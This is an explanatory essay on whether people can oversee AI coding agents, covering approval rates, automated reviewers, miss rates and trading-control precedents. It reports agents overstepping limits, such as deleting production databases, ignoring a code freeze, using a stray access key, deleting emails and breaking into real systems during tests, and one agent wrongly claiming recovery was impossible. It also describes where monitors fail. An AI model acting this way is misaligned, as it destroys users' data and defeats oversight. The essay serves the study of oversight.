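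This study measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they refused an action. The comparison between warnings also needs caution, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants with every kind of warning, but the differences are small, so the safer conclusion is that expertise didn't help.

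People are much better at catching faults when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. A permission prompt is closer to the second case, because it appears before the action can go wrong.

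More detail can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors in the records of an agent's steps. A new display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. But with the fullest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did with the conventional prompt.

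Supervision can help even when people don't identify the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing agents that operate websites avoided some manipulative designs without recognising them as manipulative. But they became more vulnerable to others outside the agent's immediate path.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts can't establish that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may well be right. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9% of prompts, close to the 100% approved by a reviewer who never read them.

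Real users refuse about 30 prompts in a thousand. If only one of the thousand is dangerous, users refused at least 29 of those prompts for another reason, such as not wanting a harmless command. The approval rate would be almost the same whether or not they refused the dangerous one, so it can't show how often people catch dangerous actions. Planted commands can, because researchers know which ones are dangerous.

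In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

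Some 77% also said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain greater privileges. If this selective checking worked, a developer could approve 97% of prompts, barely read most of them, and still stop nearly every dangerous one. Anthropic's experiment was a fair test because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. People approved 86% of them. The strategy's weakness is that people have to read a prompt to know whether it needs a careful check.

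Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code afterwards won't necessarily reveal a bad approval, because the finished code may contain no trace of a command that deleted data or a file that exposed a password.

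Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that telling developers about past accidents will fix lax review, though it probably doesn't mean that warnings make people careless.

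### Refusing a step and refusing a plan

Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of single actions but 39% of plans, so people evidently can say no to an agent. These rates don't show whether users catch danger more often in plans, because nobody planted dangerous plans and counted how many they stopped.

Part of the difference may arise because a plan contains many steps and a user may refuse it because of one. If each step independently had a 3% chance of being unacceptable, a 16-step plan would have a 39% chance of containing at least one unacceptable step. Users could therefore refuse plans more often even if they were equally strict in both cases.

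People also refuse plans to tell an agent what they want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of the refused plans were probably safe but not what the person wanted.

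Good planning might explain some of the later approvals. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put more effort into planning so that they have less to supervise later, and some have the agent ask them about missing details. After someone has corrected a plan, most of the steps that follow it should deserve approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, since a user who rejects a command may mean either.

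People can take part in planning and still leave most of the choices to the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use a coding agent to evaluate a policy. At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Neither option was a mistake, so the analysts weren't failing to catch errors.

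Checking the plan also works only if the agent follows it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers often treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did and check it instead of the code. In the invoice example, a reviewer would have been right to approve a plan to send the auditor summary totals. The hidden instructions that caused the leak reached the agent only after it had started work.

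## Does it matter that agents act faster than people can react?

An agent has to wait for approval before some actions, so its speed matters mainly for the rest. A person can oversee those only by noticing what is happening and intervening.

### Waiting for approval

A gate makes the agent wait for a person to respond. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median response time for conventional prompts was 16 seconds. At that rate, one person can answer 225 prompts an hour, and a faster agent will just spend more of the hour waiting. The delay can do harm if the agent is repairing a website that is down, but usually it only makes the work take longer.

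Speed still matters indirectly, because people who get tired of waiting turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also found that 62% of users had used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Some of these sessions may run where the agent can't damage anything valuable, but in the others the agent takes actions that used to require a person's approval.

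### How much damage happens before a halt

For an ungated action, a simple formula gives the rough size of the damage:

harm before a halt ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong customer records at ten a second. Its user notices after five minutes, takes a minute to decide that this is a mistake, and needs 30 seconds to shut the agent down. By then 390 seconds have passed and 3,900 records are gone. These numbers are only illustrative, but they make it possible to compare remedies:

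| Change to the example (illustrative) | Seconds until the halt | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 3,900 |
| Shutting down takes one second | 361 | 3,610 |
| An alarm cuts the time to notice to five seconds | 95 | 950 |
| Software halts the agent after 100 deletions | 10 | 100 |

A promise to halt a model within seconds covers only the time it takes to stop the model, which is the shortest delay in this example. The automatic limit works best because nobody has to react.

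The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and ends when the agent stops. Several real failures didn't follow that pattern.

### What took the time in real cases

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app it was building with Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. The database held records on 1,206 executives. SaaStr's account says Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

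In a message quoted by Fortune (2025), the agent said the damage took "seconds". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces a post in which Lemkin wondered if the deletion had happened "between my last session and now", so he probably didn't see it happen. Neither he nor The Register says how long the gap was. Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version of the database, which the agent had wrongly said was impossible.

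*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes software for car-rental firms. An agent working on a routine task deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider. Crane contacted the provider's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete. More than 30 hours later, the provider still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy.

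Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. That would have given someone at PocketOS time to think. The person would still have had to recognise the danger, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do when they saw a dangerous command.

Software can also check an action before letting it run. Anthropic describes a long session at the company in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, so no damage could build up in the meantime. Anthropic chose this case as one of three successes for an article promoting the reviewer, so it is evidence that software can catch such commands, but not of how often it does.

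Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, noticed that an AI agent was deleting her emails but couldn't stop it right away. In February 2026 she had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. The inbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. In the exchange reproduced in Willison (2026), at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:03 she was still ordering it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

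Yue noticed the problem and decided what to do within about a minute. But a message telling an agent to stop is only more text for the model to interpret, so a reliable stop control has to act on the program from outside.

The longest delays by far were in noticing. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest activity dated from April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and had found three incidents by the next day. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

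Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, that the company found only in August. Each run had involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene, so the agents' speed was not the main obstacle. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the test logs among the measures that could have helped.

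Halting the agent wouldn't always have ended the damage either. One model uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and stopping the model afterwards would have left the software online. It stayed there for about an hour until the registry's own security system removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic later tested its monitoring software on these cases. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, but software that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the malicious upload, because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the software accepted this. People also can't rely on an agent to stop itself. One model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

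### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers had to control fast, high-volume software long before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock market. According to the US securities regulator's findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that no longer counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders were filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

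An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the same fault there.

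The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any automatic control, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

US law already required automatic limits. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders if they break preset capital limits, exceed appropriate prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's own compliance review had earlier concluded that its controls were adequate without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned, so automatic controls can give false assurance too.

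The US rule doesn't expressly require a way to cancel orders, but the EU's later *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Firms must also have automatic limits on the price, size and volume of orders. After a set number of repeated trades, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the triggering event.

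EU rules for trading venues, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, require exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders can't reverse completed trades, so it couldn't have undone the 4 million trades Knight had already made. Only a limit that acted before the trades could have prevented them.

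### Is trading a better precedent?

Trading is a better precedent than welfare or sentencing for the work that agents do without approval. The EU trading rules rely on people to set limits in advance, respond to alarms and decide when to restart the system. They don't depend on anyone reading each order, which nobody at a trading firm could do with millions of orders in 45 minutes. Sentencing is still the closer comparison for permission prompts, where a person decides individual cases.

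The trading rules are more useful as a design than as proof that the design works. The US rule was in force when Knight failed. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists unreasonable capital limits among firms' failings. A limit set too high gives little protection even if the software enforces it perfectly.

A bigger difficulty is that every trade has a price and a size, and the firm's losses show up in dollars. Companies can set similar numerical limits on some of what agents do, such as how much they spend or how many emails they delete. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have protected most of Yue's inbox. But no cap on the number of actions would have saved PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request. And the size of the two-thousand-pod command doesn't show that it was a mistake, since an engineer might want to stop that many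 processes on purpose.

Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore looks at context. Anthropic notes that uploading code can be routine if it goes to a team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one. Claude Code does have a numerical cut-off that resembles the EU's. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. But this cut-off counts blocked actions rather than harm, so it misses dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly allows.

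Alarms for agents are also harder to design. A five-second alert requires a sign of trouble that a person or a system can recognise that quickly. In the fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a researcher had such a sign for one task. He looked at a plot of a fly's front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong in the analysis. But if the agent misaligned two files by a single video frame, the plot could still look normal while every label referred to the wrong moment.

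Restricting what an agent can reach avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to choose a number or recognise a sign of trouble. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive told users after the deletion that the company was separating live databases from those used in development. Such restrictions are harder to maintain for an agent than for a trading program. A brokerage can put its controls on the few systems that send its orders to the market, but an agent may find a way around its restrictions. Crane says the PocketOS agent used an access key it found in an unrelated file. He had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

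Even a simple restriction can fail if nobody tests it. The Claude models in the cybersecurity tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew.

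## What happens when an agent takes more actions than anyone can read?

Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two of the US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. One agent plans the work and directs the others. The agents exchanged 90 messages to name two cities. Passi and Singh put the log at 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes half an hour.

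A person who reads the log might still not learn why the agent gave its answer. Passi and Singh write that users often can't tell from these records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or trusted another agent's reply. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are spread across many parts of the system, some of which change or disappear during the run.

The median turn in Claude Code, meaning the time the agent works before it stops, was about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, for *Running auto mode in production*, an article written for Anthropic about its customers. Zhou often runs three or four sessions at once,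 and one agent he started at 10 pm worked until 5 am.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI described the same problem with code in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). They warned that the volume of code agents write quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly.

### How users cut down the prompts

Many users give permission in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

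Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that allows a tool for tidying up code. But Anthropic also reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs that can run almost any code, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. About half of the users with rules let the agent run almost anything if the percentages count only them, and almost all of them do if the percentages count everyone.

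Someone who has set a broad approval rule still gets some prompts and may feel in charge of approvals, even though the most dangerous commands no longer trigger a prompt. Other users turn prompts off entirely by starting in bypass mode, which happens in a quarter of interactive sessions.

Full automatic approval becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people eventually changing that setting.

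### Do experienced users watch instead?

In the same study, users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That may be right, but the increase in interruptions is weak evidence of close supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. More than nine turns in ten still run without interruption. Some interruptions may also replace refusals, because a user who has turned off approval prompts can object only by interrupting.

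The most common reason people interrupted an agent was to add missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action wasn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

Human supervision also seems to be less common in complex tasks, where there is most to read. When agents worked through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

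### Reading a random sample

A reviewer who can't read everything could read a random sample. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, three of them harmful, and the reviewer reads 300. Each harmful action has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the sample has about a 9% chance (1 − 0.97³) of containing at least one.

| Actions read, out of 10,000 | Chance of including at least one of the three | Reading time at 16 seconds each |
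|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9% | 1.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 27% | 4.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 49% | 8.9 hours |
| 6,300 | 95% | 28 hours |

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt. The reader also has to recognise the harmful action. If readers recognised it only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the 9% chance would fall to about 1%.

A clean sample can give false assurance. If a random sample of 300 actions from a run of 10,000 contains no harmful ones, the standard 95% upper limit on the share of harmful actions is still about 1%, or about 100 actions in the full run.

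Sampling works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If an agent saved files in the wrong folder in 3% of its actions, a sample of 300 actions would contain about nine examples, and the user could correct the instructions. But sampling offers little protection against a rare disaster, which has already happened by the time anyone reads the log.

### Reviewing plans and batches

Reviewing a plan replaces hundreds of small decisions with a few larger ones, and users refuse 39% of plans. However, agents revise their plans as they work, so the later part of a long run may not resemble what the user approved. A tool could ask again whenever the plan changes, but asking about every small change would bring back the constant prompts.

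The alternative is to review a batch of finished work. Zhou's agent worked for seven hours overnight and left him three pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) to read and decide on in the morning.

Batch review works for changes that can wait. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested YoloFS, a system that holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until a person accepts them. In their test, however, the agent reviewed its own changes after each command. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, no better than the 19.7% with no approval step. One reason was that the agent could undo a change to a file but couldn't take back a password it had already sent.

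### Asking only about risky actions

A person would have far less to read if the agent asked only about risky actions. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions through its public API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If only those needed approval, a person would review 80 of every 10,000 actions.

This depends on sorting the actions correctly. Anthropic used a model to make its estimate from the context of each action, with no information about what happened outside that context. People can also misjudge which actions are risky. Crane didn't know that the access key his agent found at PocketOS could delete data, so he might have classed its use as routine.

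Some systems adjust the sorting to the user. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks for approval less often if its user usually gives it. With a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent checked in less often and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It kept its checks for serious warning signs, such as changes to security-sensitive files, regardless of the user's record.

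Those fixed checks matter because a high approval rate may only mean that the user has stopped reading the prompts. In that case, asking less often might help a tired user concentrate on the remaining prompts, but it would also remove prompts on the basis of approvals given without thought.

Agents pick out some decisions for human review by stopping to ask. In the autonomy study, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. But an agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one has no reason to ask about it.

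### Setting limits beforehand

Software can limit what an agent does without anyone reading its actions as it works. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company keeps its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox, which restricts the files and services it can reach. OpenAI allows connections to expected internet addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access to something outside the sandbox. Engineers at Nuro combine software review with a few firm limits. They ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

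Written instructions are easier to set up, but they take judgment too. The fruit-fly researchers argued over how much of their method to give the agent. Sparse instructions left it to make its own assumptions, but detailed ones risked doing the scientific work for it. In a small trial, the agent performed slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Instructions also aren't enforceable limits, and Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's freeze.

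### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can check far more actions than a person could. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and those covered by the user's narrow standing rules. It sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect and undo them later.
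3. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If that check flags the action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After repeated blocks, Claude Code hands control back to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

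The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to win approval, and the contents so that instructions hidden in them couldn't influence the review. But this also deprives the reviewer of some useful facts. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", for example, the reviewer may not be able to check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

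The model has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing other people's review. The model also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. A user who says "cancel my job" hasn't authorised the agent to pick the job with the most similar name, which might belong to a colleague.

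The second check greatly reduces false alarms but misses more overstepping, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted for far fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the quick check alone would have blocked 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. Adding the second check cut the false alarms to 40 but raised the misses to 17%.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the approver changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99% of requests. As with the 97% that people approve in Claude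 Code, this figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests the reviewer approves.

### How often the software misses danger

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies enormously with the kind of test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not reported | 7% |
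| Anthropic, commands planted in the coding study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the software reviewed | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from agents that overstepped while trying to help. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

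Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested that kind of judgment in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests of varying vagueness. In one example, it had to clean up old jobs on a shared computer system while leaving some similar-looking jobs alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142.

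Auto mode allows some of the agent's actions without sending them to the reviewing model. Of the actions the model did review, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no check.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested one model as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

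Like Allegheny's hotline staff, the user may have an advantage over the software with such requests, because only the user knows for certain what they meant. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on these requests, so we don't know whether users would spot the wrong target in a prompt. But checking the target seems a better use of their attention than looking for commands that software can recognise as dangerous.

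The text of a command also doesn't always reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 tasks that could lead to harm, using other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks. The same agent with no approval step, run in a different test program, caused harm in 19.7%. In the same auto-mode setup, harm fell to 10.0% when a reviewer could first see what each command did in an isolated copy of the system. People who approve ordinary permission prompts don't see those results either.

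Testing can improve the reviewing software. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the software more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests the improvement wasn't limited to known attacks. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agents to do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

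Even with the 17% miss rate, the software would do far better than sampling. If it reviewed the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, it would stop about 2.5 of the three harmful ones on average and raise about 40 false alarms. If its misses were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one harmful action got through.

### Does software review answer the critique?

In Anthropic's study, software review caught far more clearly dangerous commands than people did, so for those commands it is a good answer to the performance claim. But users now have to trust a reviewer whose decisions they mostly don't check.

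Many agents already take more actions than anyone can read. Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it. In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told her that employees "don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore".

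Users can't easily judge from everyday experience whether this trust is justified, because they see what the software blocks but often not what it wrongly allows. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Vorwerck's article presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured earlier, a session with 26 actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A Gusto engineer said the blocks he saw made sense, but that is evidence about false alarms, not about actions the reviewer wrongly allowed.

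The same problem arises in *Loomis*, where the court relied on judges' oversight without good evidence that it worked. A software reviewer is easier to test than a judge, though, because researchers can run the same thousand dangerous commands past it after every update. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it, and Anthropic has published more such evidence for its software than the Wisconsin court had for its judges.

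That evidence doesn't tell a company how much the reviewer will miss in the company's work, since the results range from 5.7% to 81%. The company could find out more by testing the reviewer on dangerous versions of its routine tasks, in an isolated copy of its systems. A person could do this much more easily than read 10,000 actions, though someone would have to repeat the test when the software or the work changed.

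Anthropic advises checking high-stakes changes by hand. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, does this on production systems, where he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself. The advice makes sense if people are much more careful with a few important actions than Anthropic's testers were with a long series of prompts. But in Claude Code, manual approval replaces the automated reviewer, so someone who switches to it and then approves the prompts without checking them has less protection than before.

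## Can people check work that is beyond their own ability?

Long before AI agents existed, reviewers had to check systems that outperformed them. Simple risk tools often predicted better than the officials who used them, and most bail judges who overrode such a tool made the results worse. But those officials could understand what they were approving, because a proposal like "release this defendant" is clear even to someone who can't tell whether it is wise.

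A reviewer may not understand what an agent proposes. A developer may have to approve code in a programming language they barely know, or a command whose effects depend on parts of the system they have never seen. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, and give the example of an experienced developer using an agent to work in a new language. Such a reviewer can read a permission prompt carefully and still not know whether to approve the action.

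### When a person makes a better system worse

Adding a weaker reviewer to a stronger system often lowers its performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

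The result depended on who was better to begin with. Two of the experiments show the pattern in their accuracy rates:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Someone who can identify birds can probably also tell when software has misidentified one, but a person who does little better than chance at spotting fake reviews has no good way of knowing when to overrule software that does much better.

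These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, but a later trial with a stronger model had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors gained very little from a system that outperformed them, though the trial didn't test oversight directly because they weren't reviewing a finished diagnosis.

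In both cases the person made the final decision. A reviewer who can only add a veto can't lower the catch rate, however weak they are. In Anthropic's coding experiment, though, the veto would barely have raised it. The risk is that a confused reviewer will also veto harmless actions.

### When checking is easier than doing

A weaker reviewer can check a stronger system's work if the answer is hard to find but easy to test. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand. Anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute by multiplying them, however capable the person or machine that found them.

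Long arguments usually aren't easier to check than to write. The writer needs to find only one route to the conclusion, but a reader looking for mistakes has to examine every step and may not understand some of them. Computers can now do much of this checking for mathematical proofs.

One case involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the number theorist Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on November 20, 2026, announcing a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released the proof itself without a paper, only as source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof.

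The code ran to 17 million lines. Someone who read one line a second without stopping would need about 197 days. Yet the Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for its confidence:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
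2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A proof checker uses a program called a kernel, which applies fixed rules to check whether each small step follows from what came before. The kernel doesn't need to be more capable than the proof's author or understand the overall argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules of the code compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written kernel checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

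Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the AI that helped find the proof. The verdict came from the kernels, which other people could also run. The connection would be worrying if the verdict had depended on Claude's judgment.

People still had to review the statement of the theorem, because every kernel would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The statement was a short text that they were able to judge, and they left the millions of lines that nobody could read for computers to check.

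A computer-checked proof can be trustworthy without being understood. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), formal proofs let mathematicians build on a result regardless of where it was published. But mathematicians may still want to know what is new about the result. When Claude produced an earlier result about the zeta function, Anthropic had it checked in Lean, and two of the company's mathematicians studied how it related to previous research, which Lean's proof-checking kernel can't determine.

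Few of the tasks people give to agents are stated as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer can sometimes write an exact requirement, for example that a function must return its input list in alphabetical order, and software can then check the agent's code against it. But nobody can check "clean up old branches" this way until someone decides which branches count as old and whether to delete the shared copies too, and users make vague requests partly to avoid those decisions.

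### When the numbers are right and the method is wrong

The agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group produced the exact answer expected, but that wasn't enough to make its work correct. Passi and Singh describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

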